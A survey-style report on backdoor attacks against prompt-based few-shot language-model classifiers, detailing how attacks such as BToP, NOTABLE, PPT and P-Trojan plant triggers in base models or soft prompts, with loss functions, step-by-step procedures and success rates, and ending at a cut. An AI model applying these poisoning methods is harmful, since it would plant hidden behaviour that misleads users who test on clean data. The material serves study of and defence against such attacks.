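# Trustworthiness of prompt-based few-shot learning in pre-trained language models

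## Learning from a few examples, and where tampering can enter

A pre-trained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words by training on a very large body of text. For years, the standard way to adapt one to a specific task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, was to train it further on thousands of labelled examples. Prompt-based few-shot learning needs far fewer, typically 16 per class. The user rewrites the task as text with a gap and takes the answer from the words the model predicts are likely to fill it.

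People who use few-shot learning seldom build the model themselves. They download a base model (a pre-trained model not yet adapted to a task) and may also take a prompt or some labelled examples from a stranger. Any of these can contain a planted fault, and the user has only a few dozen examples to check for one.

### Classification as filling a blank

Schick and Schütze (2020) set out the basic method in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*. The method needs a template and a set of label words. The template is fixed text wrapped around the input, with a blank for the model to fill. Each label word's probability in the blank counts towards a class, and the mapping between classes and label words is called a verbalizer. To sort news articles, for instance, Schick and Schütze put a blank next to the article and used "World", "Sports",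 "Business" and "Tech" as the label words for the four classes.

Prompt-based few-shot learning suits masked language models, which learn during pre-training to predict words hidden from a sentence. For each blank, the model outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Much of the research uses RoBERTa-large, a masked language model from 2019 that takes up about 1.4 gigabytes.

Xi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks*, write the rule for reading off a class as a sum:

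$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{v \in V_y} p(\text{blank} = v \mid T(x))$$

Here $x$ is the input, $T(x)$ is the input inside its template, and $V_y$ is the set of label words for class $y$. If "great" and "good" both stand for the positive class, the score for that class is the sum of their probabilities. The model predicts the class with the largest score.

Take the review "I would highly recommend this." and a template that adds "It was ___." after it, with "great" as the only label word for positive and "terrible" as the only one for negative. Suppose the model gives "great" a probability of 0.62 and "terrible" 0.21, with the remaining 0.17 going to words that stand for neither class. Dividing each of the two scores by their total, 0.83, gives class probabilities of about 0.75 for positive and 0.25 for negative. *Few-Shot Text Generation with Pattern-Exploiting Training* (2020) writes out this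 step. Schick and Schütze get the same figures by exponentiating the model's raw scores for the label words alone and dividing each result by their sum.

Not all systems add up the scores. *PromptRad* (Lin, Lo and colleagues, 2026) labels reports of liver scans and gives each finding several medical synonyms, but keeps only the highest-scoring one. It also treats every finding as a separate yes-or-no question, because one report can mention several.

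The choice of label words affects accuracy. In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) trained RoBERTa-large on 16 film-review sentences per class from SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset, and changed only these words. Accuracy averaged 92.7% with "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative, 91.5% with "cat" and "dog", and 83.2% with "great" and "terrible" swapped. The model therefore relies partly on associations it learned in pre-training, and 32 examples only partly overcome those associations when the label words conflict with them. A user who downloads a model is relying on associations that someone else trained into it.

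### Three ways of adapting the model

*Prompt-based fine-tuning* can change every weight in the model. The user writes the labelled examples as fill-in-the-blank prompts and trains the model to give the right label word more probability. Ordinary fine-tuning adds a new classification layer, which for a two-class task on RoBERTa-large means 2,048 new parameters starting from random values. Gao and colleagues pointed out that 32 examples are very few to learn these from. Their method adds no new parameters, and it scored 92.7% on SST-2, compared with 81.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. They also set the data split that most later work follows, with 16 training examples per class and a validation set of the same size for choosing settings, since a larger one would provide extra labels.

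*Prompt tuning* leaves the model frozen and trains only a soft prompt, a short run of vectors placed in front of the input. The model processes them as if they were words, but they need not match any word. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, give the arithmetic for the largest version of T5, a Google model: a fully tuned copy has 11 billion parameters for each task, while a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480. At that size prompt tuning matched full tuning on a set of language-understanding tasks, and at smaller sizes it lagged. Those experiments used whole training sets, so they say little about how well prompt tuning does with 16 examples. (The name causes trouble. Lin and colleagues use "prompt-tuning" for a method that updates the model's weights, which in the terms used here is prompt-based fine-tuning.)

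With *in-context learning*, the user puts worked examples, called demonstrations, in the prompt before the new input, and the model continues the pattern. The model itself does not change, so the adaptation lasts only as long as the demonstrations stay in the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested this on GPT-3, typically with 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as fit in the model's input.

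All three were still in use in 2026, though for different jobs. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) tested RoBERTa-large on 11 datasets with 16 labeled examples per class. Prompt-based fine-tuning averaged 90.5% accuracy, compared with 84.7% for ordinary fine-tuning and 86.2% for LoRA, which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. But on CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, prompt-based fine-tuning scored 57.8% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 69.9%.

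The method is most appealing when labels are scarce and the data should stay in-house. Lin and colleagues trained their small local model on 32 liver reports and reached an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed findings and false alarms) of 89.2, against 88.7 for GPT-4 and 58.6 for conventional fine-tuning. Their model used a template found by automatic search, and it scored 83.7 with a hand-written one. By 2026, outside services offered better models than GPT-4. *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies templates and label words to hate speech in Roman Urdu (Urdu written in Latin letters).

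Cost is another reason to keep small classifiers. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, found that fine-tuned RoBERTa-type models matched or beat prompted large models on standard tasks, with cost and delay one to two orders of magnitude lower. However, the small models were trained on full datasets of 25,000 examples or more, so the result supports using small models in general but not few-shot training in particular.

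Prompt tuning is less widely used than LoRA. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as "Niche" and LoRA as "Standard", and Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models*, describe it as often unstable and typically weaker than LoRA. Its appeal is for running many tasks on one large model. In a test on a 20-billion-parameter model with 32 simultaneous requests, *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) reports 715 output tokens a second with a soft prompt, 299 with LoRA add-ons kept separate from the weights, and 721 with no adaptation. Soft prompt files are also very small. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which adapts models that handle images and text, the smallest LoRA file was about 1,400 times the size of the soft prompt. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy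 through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) uses soft prompts to make models that grade text agree more closely with human graders.

In-context learning is the option for models that users can reach only through a company's interface, without access to the weights. Park and colleagues name GPT-6 as an example. They also note that the method's main weakness is that accuracy can vary a lot with the wording of the instructions and the choice and order of the demonstrations.

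### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase or a pattern such as a writing style. In classification, the attacker usually wants triggered inputs to receive a particular label, called the target class. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes a clinical model that classifies hospital notes correctly unless a note contains the trigger, in which case it returns the class the attacker chose in advance.

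Training a model to behave like this takes two demands at once. Xi and colleagues write them as a single objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\,\ell(f_\theta(x),\, y) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(\tilde{x},t)\in D_p}\,\ell(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, t)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, $f_\theta$ the model, and $\ell$ a loss that grows as the model's answer moves away from the desired one. The first term measures the loss on clean examples $D_c$ against the true label $y$. The second measures the loss on poisoned examples $D_p$ against the target class $t$, regardless of the text. Poisoned examples are training examples to which the attacker has added the trigger. The weight of the second term is $\lambda$.

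With the second term alone, the model could learn to answer $t$ to everything, which the user would quickly notice. The first term prevents this by rewarding correct answers on every clean input. The two terms conflict very little when the trigger is rare in ordinary text, so attackers choose rare triggers. An attack is judged by its clean accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and its attack success rate, which is roughly the share of triggered inputs on which the attack works.

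The same objective applies when the model is frozen. *PPT* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) leaves the weights unchanged and minimises the objective over the vectors of a soft prompt, again with one term for clean inputs and one for triggered inputs. Because the classifier takes its answer from the word predicted for a blank, the attack here links the trigger to a label word.

In-context learning has no training step, so the objective has nothing to optimise, but a backdoor can still be defined by the model's behaviour. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) accordingly sorts attacks by how many weights they train: all of them, a small added set, or none. An attack that trains no weights is placed in the instructions or demonstrations and relies on the model's ability to follow a pattern.

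### Where tampering can enter

Each way of adapting a model exposes the user to different people.

| Point of entry | Who controls it | Adaptations exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Whoever trained it, or uploaded the copy that the user downloads | All three |
| Learned soft prompt | Whoever trained and published it | Prompt tuning |
| Training examples | Whoever collected and labelled them | Prompt-based fine-tuning, prompt tuning |
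| Demonstrations | Whoever writes them, or adds to the pool from which software selects them | In-context learning |
| Run-time input | Anyone who can send text to the classifier | All three |

Tampering with the base model has the widest reach, since one poisoned upload can end up in many unrelated classifiers. Xi and colleagues study a malicious provider in a setting deliberately hard for the defender. The attacker has the full training set for the user's task, some 6,900 sentences for SST-2, while the user has 32 sentences, little computing power, and no knowledge of the trigger or how the attacker planted it. Real attackers will often know less about how a downloaded model will be used.

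A soft prompt is small, but it is harder to inspect than a template made of ordinary words, which a user can at least read. Lester and colleagues looked for meaning in their trained vectors and found little beyond traces of the class names used to initialize them. Du and colleagues point to OpenPrompt, a software framework in which users can import templates and label words and load prompts trained by third parties. They also consider an attacker who lacks the user's data and trains the prompt on a similar dataset or on one from a different field.

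A small training set is easy to check, but each example makes up a large share of it. Someone who wrote all 32 examples has little to fear from tampering with the training data, and anyone can read 32 examples in a few minutes. But if each class has 16 examples, altering one affects about 6% of its class. In a large dataset, an attacker would need to alter hundreds or thousands of examples to reach that proportion.

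Demonstrations are often the user's own text, but Park and colleagues describe a family of methods that automatically choose demonstrations for each new input by retrieving the most similar items from a pool. If outsiders can add to the pool, for example because it includes past customer messages, they can get text into the prompt without altering the application.

Run-time input is the only entry point that every attack needs. A backdoor in the model or the prompt does nothing until an input contains its trigger, so the attacker must also be able to send text to the classifier or rely on someone else to do so. This is no obstacle with a spam filter or a content moderator, because the attacker writes the inputs. Access to the input can also be enough by itself, since an attacker can search for an adversarial trigger, a phrase that makes an untampered model fail.

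### Trustworthiness, and the argument for concern

A few-shot classifier is trustworthy here if it behaves on untested inputs, including hostile ones, as the user would expect from testing. It can meet this standard without being very accurate. A classifier that gets 70% right both in testing and afterwards is weak but trustworthy. A classifier that scores 93% in testing but outputs the target class whenever an attacker wants it to is untrustworthy, even if the attacker does this only once a year.

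Ordinary testing works because the test examples resemble the inputs that come later, so that accuracy on the first is a fair estimate of accuracy on the second. An attacker who chooses the inputs breaks that link. The case for thinking that few-shot users are especially exposed to this rests on four premises:

1. **Users test on clean data.** They have no triggered inputs to test on, because they do not know what the trigger is or whether there is one.
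2. **A backdoored model passes such tests.** The first term of the training objective is there to make sure of it. Du and colleagues describe poisoned models as keeping high accuracy on the original task, and Zhao and colleagues describe the backdoor as dormant until the trigger appears.
3. **Light adaptation leaves the backdoor in place.** Prompt tuning and in-context learning do not touch the base model's weights. Prompt-based fine-tuning can change all of them, but it trains on a few dozen examples, and if none contains the trigger then nothing in the training penalises the planted response.
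4. **Few examples starve defences of statistics.** Many defences look for inputs that depart from what is normal for the task, and they have to estimate what is normal from the user's own data. Xi and colleagues argue that defences built for ordinary fine-tuning need reliable estimates of this kind and so perform poorly with 16 examples per class.

If all four premises hold, a user can deploy a backdoored classifier that has good test results and have no practical way of learning that anything is wrong. The premises about testing apply to anyone who downloads a model, however much data they have. The premises about light adaptation and scarce statistics are tied to few-shot learning, since a user with thousands of labelled examples could train the model much more and would have far more data for estimating statistics. The premise about light adaptation is needed only when the tampering is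 in the base model. When it is in a downloaded soft prompt or in the demonstrations, the adaptation itself carries the backdoor, so the argument holds without that premise.

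## Backdoors inherited from the base model

An attacker who uploads a tampered base model does not know who will download it. The user picks the task, template, label words and examples, and the user's training could overwrite the backdoor. Researchers therefore test the claim that a backdoor survives light adaptation. They plant one in a model, adapt the model on clean data as a user would, and then add the trigger to test inputs.

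The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) divides these backdoors by what the attacker has to know. A task-specific backdoor is built for one kind of task, which the attacker must guess, while a task-agnostic backdoor is meant to work whatever the user does with the model.

### Planting a backdoor without knowing the task

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) presented an early task-agnostic attack in *BadPre*. They continued the pre-training of BERT, a masked language model older than RoBERTa, after inserting a trigger into some of the sentences and replacing the right word for the blank with a random one. They then fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way on ten tasks. On SST-2, the film-review dataset, the model scored 92.4% on clean sentences, slightly better than a model built from untampered BERT. With a trigger in the sentence, it scored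 51.3%, about the same as guessing.

One variant of the attack failed. When Chen and colleagues replaced the right word with its antonym, the backdoor did not carry over, and accuracy on triggered SST-2 sentences stayed at 92.3%. They suspect this is because a word and its opposite fit the same contexts. If so, the antonym version barely changed how the base model represents a sentence, so models later trained from it had little to inherit.

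Random corruption makes a classifier wrong without letting the attacker pick the answer. BToP, short for Backdoor Triggers on Prompt-based Learning, gives more control and targets prompt-based fine-tuning. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, adapted it from an earlier attack on ordinary fine-tuning called NeuBA. It exploits the way a masked language model fills a blank. The model first computes a vector for the blank, 1,024 numbers long in RoBERTa-large, and then works out the word probabilities from that vector alone. Anyone who can fix the vector can fix the answer. The attack runs as follows:

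1. The attacker chooses six triggers, each a single rare token, and gives each one a target vector.
2. The attacker continues the pre-training of RoBERTa-large for one pass over 30,000 sentences of ordinary text, each with a blank. When a sentence has no trigger, the model learns to predict the missing word as before. When it has one, the model learns to bring the blank's vector close to that trigger's target.
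3. A user downloads the model, writes a few clean examples in a template of their own, and trains on them.
4. That training teaches the model which vectors should lead to which label word. In doing so it divides up the whole space of possible vectors, including the six targets, even though no clean example comes near them.
5. The attacker adds a trigger to an input, and the classifier returns whichever label that trigger's target vector has ended up with.

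The loss that the attacker minimises in step 2 has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_P + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\lVert F(x, t_i) - v_i\rVert_2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_P$ is the normal pre-training loss, $K$ is the number of triggers (six), $D$ is the set of sentences, and $F(x, t_i)$ is the blank's vector when sentence $x$ contains trigger $t_i$. The second part measures how far that vector lies from its target $v_i$. The formula includes no task, template or label word.

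The attack would fail if the user's training in step 3 changed the model so much that the trigger no longer produced the target vector. Xu and colleagues assume that prompt-based fine-tuning changes the model very little, because the model was already filling in blanks before it.

### Why six target vectors tend to cover two labels

The attacker cannot know in advance which label a target vector will lead to. To make the model misclassify any input in a two-class task, the attacker needs at least one trigger for each label. Xu and colleagues say only that more triggers cover more labels, but a simplified calculation shows why their particular choice works well.

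Each target vector repeats a pattern of four numbers 256 times. The patterns are the six ways of arranging two 1s and two −1s, which form three pairs of opposites:

$$\pm(1, 1, -1, -1), \qquad \pm(1, -1, 1, -1), \qquad \pm(1, -1, -1, 1)$$

Vectors from different pairs are orthogonal: multiplying them position by position and adding up the products gives zero.

Suppose the classifier chooses between "great" and "terrible" by the sign of $w \cdot v + c$, where $v$ is the blank's vector, $w$ is the direction that separates the two label words, and $c$ is a constant bias towards one of them. This is an approximation, because the real step from vector to word is not quite linear. Two opposite vectors $v$ and $-v$ then score $w \cdot v + c$ and $-w \cdot v + c$. These scores have different signs whenever $|w \cdot v|$ is larger than $|c|$, so the two vectors then produce different labels.

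The attacker uses three pairs of triggers because $w$ can happen to be almost orthogonal to one pair, which may then fail to cover both labels. For example, suppose the vectors have only four numbers, with $w = (0.5, -0.2, 0.1, 0.3)$ and $c = 0.3$. The first pair scores 0.2 and 0.4, so both of its triggers lead to "great". The second scores 0.8 and −0.2 and the third 1.2 and −0.6, so each of these pairs covers both labels. The attack can still fail, since a classifier that leaned heavily towards one label would assign that label to all six vectors, but using three orthogonal directions makes failure less likely.

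### How well BToP survived few-shot training

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on RoBERTa-large with six datasets: fake reviews, fake news, hate speech, two sets of film reviews, and AG News, which has four classes of news story. They trained on 16 examples per class, or 64 for fake reviews and fake news, which are harder. Each dataset had four templates, two with a few hand-written words and two with only the blank and the text. The blank came either before or after the text.

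The attack success rate averaged 99.5%, ranging from 98.1% on the longer film reviews to 100% on AG News. It changed little with up to 128 examples per class, whereas the adversarial triggers that Xu and colleagues found in the untampered model grew weaker with more examples. A plot of the blank's vectors after training still showed triggered and clean inputs in clearly separate groups, so light training had not removed the backdoor, as the attackers expected.

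Xu and colleagues took the inputs that the classifier got right and counted an attack as successful if any of the six triggers changed the prediction. In a two-class task, if all six triggers led to "positive", no positive review could change, and the success rate on balanced data would be only about 50%. Scores near 100% therefore mean that the triggers covered both labels. AG News has four classes, and triggers that led to just two of them would be enough to make every article wrong, so a score of 100% does not show that an attacker could choose any class.

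Accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to normal. For fake reviews, it was 83.8% with the backdoored model and 85.9% with the original. A user who compared the models might notice the two-point gap but could easily attribute it to the choice of training examples, since accuracy varied by about as much between templates.

### NOTABLE: tying triggers to words

A BToP attacker does not control which label a trigger produces. In *NOTABLE*, Mei, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to gain that control by guessing the label words in advance. Users of prompt-based classifiers tend to choose from a small set of words such as "good", "bad", "yes" and "no", so an attacker can tie a trigger to the whole set without knowing which word a given user will pick.

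They made a positive and a negative list of these words, which they call anchors. Each list had five common label words and 25 more found by search. To find these, they trained a simple classifier on the vectors that the model computed for blanks and kept the words that the classifier scored highest for each list. They then inserted a trigger into 10% of the texts in two public datasets, one of restaurant and business reviews and one of reading-comprehension questions, and trained the model to predict positive anchors for those texts. The users' tasks in the later tests came from other datasets.

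The two lists complement each other. The attack succeeded on 70.1% of triggered inputs in a test on toxic tweets when it used only the common label words, and on 67.8% of long film reviews when it used only the searched words. With both lists, it succeeded at least 99.9% of the time in each test.

Mei and colleagues also tested which part of the model holds the backdoor. A language model has an embedding layer, which turns each word into a vector, and an encoder, a stack of layers that combines these vectors in context. When they froze the embedding layer while planting the backdoor, the attack's success rate stayed above 99% on three tasks. When they froze the encoder, it fell to 35.0% on SST-2 and to about 14% on the other two. On those two tasks, the success rate on an untampered model was 18.5% and 9.2%, so freezing the encoder left practically no backdoor. They conclude that the encoder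 learns a shortcut from the trigger to the anchor words that does not depend on the words of any template.

After users trained the models on clean data, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of triggered inputs in all six tasks, with both BERT and a smaller version called DistilBERT. In four of the tasks, the success rate was at least 98% on both models. The 100% success rate on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, overstates the backdoor's effect. A clean BERT model given the same trigger also produced the attacker's answer on 47.3% of inputs, because it often made that error anyway. The backdoor therefore accounts for about half of the 100%.

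The training sets that Mei and colleagues list have between 2,490 and 10,000 examples, so these were not few-shot experiments. This makes the results stronger evidence that the backdoor survives, because it withstood far more clean training than a few-shot user could give it. The attack also survived ordinary fine-tuning without a prompt, with a success rate of at least 98.5% for each of eight triggers on three tasks.

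### Does BToP need the user's template?

Mei and colleagues say BToP works only if users adopt hand-written prompts that the attacker has designated, and they present NOTABLE as a way to overcome this weakness. Xu and colleagues instead assume an attacker with no access to the user's task, data or finished model. If Mei and colleagues are right, BToP is much less of a threat, because few users would take a template from the attacker.

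Three papers report relevant experiments: the two in the dispute and *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023), which is mainly about a defence but also tests BToP against users who train a soft prompt.

| Experiment | User's prompt | User's training | BToP's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Four simple templates per task | 16 or 64 examples per class | 98.1–100% on six tasks |
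| Mei and colleagues | Hand-written text prompt | 5,000–10,000 examples | SST-2 98.5%, toxic tweets 93.5%, BoolQ 80.1% |
| Mei and colleagues | Text prompt found by automatic search | 5,000–10,000 examples | SST-2 86.7%, toxic tweets 76.9%, BoolQ 15.3% |
| Wei and colleagues | Soft prompt, with the base model frozen | 2,490–9,427 examples | Over 99% on five tasks, 76–92% on the sixth |

BToP plants its backdoor using plain sentences with a blank in them, without any user's template, yet the backdoor worked with all four templates in the original tests. It also worked with soft prompts, whose vectors the attacker could not have foreseen. The attack therefore does not require users to adopt the attacker's prompt.

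BToP lost strength when Mei and colleagues switched to automatically found prompts, and it nearly stopped working on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. The original four templates may have helped BToP because they all placed the trigger between the blank and the text, so it was always close to the blank. Mei and colleagues put the trigger in the middle of the text, which can be far from the blank in a BoolQ passage.

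The prompt probably doesn't fully explain the 15.3%. With soft prompts and a frozen model, BToP succeeded on 99.9% of BoolQ inputs. In the experiment where it failed, the user had retrained the model on 10,000 examples, which gives the backdoor much more chance to fade. The same amount of retraining with a hand-written prompt left the success rate at 80.1%, so the drop to 15.3% seems to depend on both the soft prompt and the retraining. The counting may also differ, because Wei and colleagues accept a change to any wrong class by any of six triggers, while Mei and colleagues count only changes to the attacker's target. Nobody has varied the prompt, the amount of training and the trigger's position separately. The original result is the closest match for a user with 16 examples per class and a simple template, and it gives no reason to expect the backdoor to fail.

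NOTABLE held up better across prompts. On the same three tasks, it scored between 91.3% and 100% with hand-written prompts and between 92.3% and 100% with automatic ones. With soft prompts, Mei and colleagues compared it with another attack, BadPrompt, instead of BToP. NOTABLE scored 99.5% on SST-2, 99.9% on toxic tweets and 88.0% on BoolQ, while BadPrompt scored between 49% and 66%. BadPrompt was at a disadvantage because its designers assumed the victim would use the attacker's model and prompt without retraining.

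Mei and colleagues attribute NOTABLE's advantage over BToP to working in the encoder rather than on embeddings. This is doubtful, because BToP's loss applies to the encoder's output vector, so minimising it would normally change the encoder too. A simpler explanation is that NOTABLE trains the model to predict label words, which stay the same across prompts, whereas BToP relies on an arbitrary vector that each user's training has to map to a label afresh.

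### Is prompt tuning more exposed than fine-tuning?

Prompt tuning leaves the base model frozen, so it should preserve a backdoor perfectly. Wei and colleagues tested this with POR, a task-agnostic attack that resembles BToP but fixes the vector that ordinary classifiers read, whereas BToP fixes the blank's vector. They planted the backdoor in RoBERTa-base and adapted the model to AG News with training sets of increasing size. As the training set grew, the attack success rate fell gradually with fine-tuning but stayed high with prompt tuning.

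The explanation is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old behaviour as it learns something new. Fine-tuning on clean data changes the weights that hold the backdoor, even though nobody is trying to remove it, while prompt tuning leaves those weights fixed. After training on 6,000 examples, the prompt-tuned model still mapped inputs containing the trigger to vectors close to the attacker's target, while the fine-tuned model's vectors for such inputs had moved far away.

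This comparison covers one attack, one model and one task, but the mechanism is simple enough that the direction of the result is believable. The result matters less for few-shot users than for others, because the gap between the two methods widens as the training set grows, and with only a few examples fine-tuning has hardly begun to weaken the backdoor. BToP's persistence at 128 examples per class is consistent with this. Wei and colleagues also cite a finding by POR's designers that its triggers weakened markedly only once the training set exceeded about 32,000 examples.

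Freezing the model does not guarantee that the attack works, either. Wei and colleagues ran 72 combinations of attack, model and task, and the success rate exceeded 99% in 39 of them but was below 20% in a few. An intact backdoor still produces the target vector, but the attack fails if the user's soft prompt and classifier map that vector to the correct class. The success rate exceeded 99% in 20 of 24 combinations with soft prompts placed only at the input, and in 19 of 48 with a variant that adds trained vectors at every layer. Wei and colleagues conclude that the simpler method is more vulnerable, but they used BToP against one method and other attacks against the other, so the difference could equally come from the attacks.

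Clean accuracy was usually within a point of normal, but on five-star restaurant reviews, a soft prompt for RoBERTa-large scored 60.8% with the clean model and 49.9% with the BToP version. That gap is large enough to notice if the user has a trusted copy of the same model for comparison.

The attack takes little compute. Wei and colleagues poisoned the public version of RoBERTa-large in less than 70 minutes on one consumer graphics card. An attacker can alter an existing language model rather than train one from scratch, then upload it again with a plausible description.

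### Larger models

BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards, and later studies use models that generate text. These studies seldom use templates and label words, and none of those described below adapts a model with 16 examples per class. They do test whether backdoors in larger models survive a user's training, with mixed results.

In several experiments, clean training weakened or disabled backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), about 100 clean examples reduced the backdoor's success rate in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. In Pythia-6.9B, the rate fell almost to zero, although this model had first been trained on 52,000 instructions. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Poisoning only 2% of the refusal examples was enough to make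 the backdoor work on over 90% of triggered prompts. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, then deactivated it.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that some backdoors survive the usual training for a chatbot. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then trained them further on example answers and finally on preferences. A trigger that produces gibberish still worked after both stages, on up to 100% of prompts, and the models behaved normally without it. A trigger that makes the model repeat its private instructions also survived, but one meant to unlock harmful answers did not. The researchers set a low standard for survival, counting any measurable difference from an unpoisoned model, but the gibberish attack would meet almost any standard.

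*MetaBackdoor* (2026) comes closest to the situation of someone who builds a classifier. It describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input, with no special word. Once the input reaches a certain length, the model reveals its system prompt, the hidden instructions that an application gives it. After fine-tuning on AG News, the model still did this about 40% of the time. It classified news with 91.55% accuracy, against 91.68% for a model without the backdoor, so a normal test would not have revealed the backdoor.

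Whether the user's training opposes the planted behaviour seems to matter more than how much the user trains, and this would explain much of the evidence above. Training on safe answers contradicts a backdoor that unlocks harmful ones, and the backdoor disappeared in both studies that tested this. A backdoor that leaks the system prompt partly survived training to sort news, which is unrelated to the leak. No experiment here separates the effect of opposing the behaviour from the effect of the amount of training.

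None of these attackers planned for the user's later training. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) tested P-Trojan, an attack designed to survive it. They used P-Trojan to plant a backdoor that makes a model refuse to classify film reviews, and compared it with a simple rare-word trigger and with BadEdit, which edits the weights directly. The table gives each attack's success rate at release and after the user has fine-tuned the model on clean SST-2 data.

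| Attack | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-word trigger | 100% → 70% | 46% → 0% | 87% → 4% |
| BadEdit | 69% → 48% | 53% → 54% | 49% → 53% |
| P-Trojan | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

P-Trojan works by choosing a trigger whose backdoor the user's own training will reinforce. Training moves a model's weights $\theta$ a small step against the gradient $g_c$ of the loss on clean data, where the gradient is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. If the backdoor has its own loss $L_b$ with gradient $g_b$, then a step of size $\eta$ changes the backdoor's loss roughly like this:

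$$L_b(\theta - \eta\, g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b \cdot g_c$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, $g_b \cdot g_c$ is positive, and a step that improves performance on the user's task also strengthens the backdoor. Cui and colleagues searched for trigger words that make the directions as similar as possible. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, their trigger scored 0.60 and the rare-word trigger 0.20. This account is incomplete, because the rare-word backdoor faded even though its score was also positive. Cui and colleagues also measured similarity on the vectors in the model's last layer, which are only a proxy for the weights that training changes.

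P-Trojan works better when the attacker correctly guesses what the user will train the model to do, although Cui and colleagues describe an attacker who cannot anticipate this. The attack fits the trigger to a particular task, and the near-perfect results come from users who go on training for that task. When the user of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on programming and mathematics after the clean-up, the success rate fell to 67%. It returned to 100% when the user mixed some film reviews back in to keep up the model's accuracy on them. That model was also noticeably worse at school mathematics, solving 41% of a set of problems, against 58.9% for a clean model with the same training.

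A few-shot user has one disadvantage compared with the users in these experiments, because 32 examples allow much less training than a full dataset. The best evidence that a small number can still help is that 100 examples weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. Prompt tuning and in-context learning do not weaken the backdoor in this way at any model size. When Cui and colleagues froze part of the Qwen model during later training to protect what it had already learned, the model kept its accuracy on film reviews, and P-Trojan still succeeded every time.

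## Backdoors carried by a learned soft prompt

A soft prompt of 20 vectors for RoBERTa-large contains 20,480 numbers, compared with about 355 million in the model. A user can confirm that every weight in the model matches the original release and still have a backdoored classifier, because the backdoor is in the prompt file. An attacker with a large dataset can train such a prompt fairly easily, but with only 16 examples per class, the same training tends to severely reduce the classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Two groups have designed attacks to avoid this problem.

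### How a few vectors can redirect a frozen model

Freezing the weights fixes how the model responds to any given input, but the soft prompt is part of the input. In each layer, every position takes in information from other positions, in proportions called attention weights, which the model recomputes for each text. The prompt's vectors also occupy positions, so they affect the vector the model computes for the blank. A clean soft prompt shifts this vector towards "great" after a favourable review and "terrible" after a hostile one. The size and direction of the shift depend on the words in the text, so training can also produce a prompt that shifts the vector towards "great" whenever a certain rare word appears.

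In *PPT*, Du and colleagues apply the usual two-part backdoor objective to the prompt's vectors alone:

$$\min_{\theta_p}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\,\ell(f(x;\theta_p),\,y) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)\in D_p}\,\mathbb{1}[f(x\oplus\Delta;\theta_p)\neq t]$$

Here $\theta_p$ is the numbers in the soft prompt, $\Delta$ is the trigger and $x\oplus\Delta$ is a text with the trigger inserted. The second part is the share of triggered texts that the model fails to assign to the target class $t$, whereas the general objective uses a loss there. Gradient descent cannot use this share directly, because changing the prompt vectors slightly usually leaves it unchanged. Du and colleagues trained on the mixed dataset by ordinary supervised learning, so the second part was presumably computed as the usual loss, measured against the target class.

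The experiments covered the base (smaller) versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5 on eight datasets for sentiment, toxic language, spam and sentence-pair tasks. The attack succeeded on at least 99.2% of triggered inputs in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. Most of this success came from the backdoored prompt. On SST-2, a clean prompt gave the target class for between 7% and 11% of the same inputs. On RTE, the success rate overstates the backdoored prompt's effect, because RoBERTa with a clean prompt already gave the target class 43.8% of the time.

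A prompt with a single vector, 768 numbers in these models, was enough to carry a backdoor with a 99% success rate. Du and colleagues also put five backdoors into one prompt for SST-5, the task of sorting film reviews into five grades, with a separate trigger for each grade. The average success rate was above 99% on all three models.

None of these experiments were few-shot. The training sets in the main experiments had between 2,240 and 94,267 examples, and Du and colleagues poisoned 10% of each, or about 6,000 reviews for SST-2.

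### What the attack costs in accuracy

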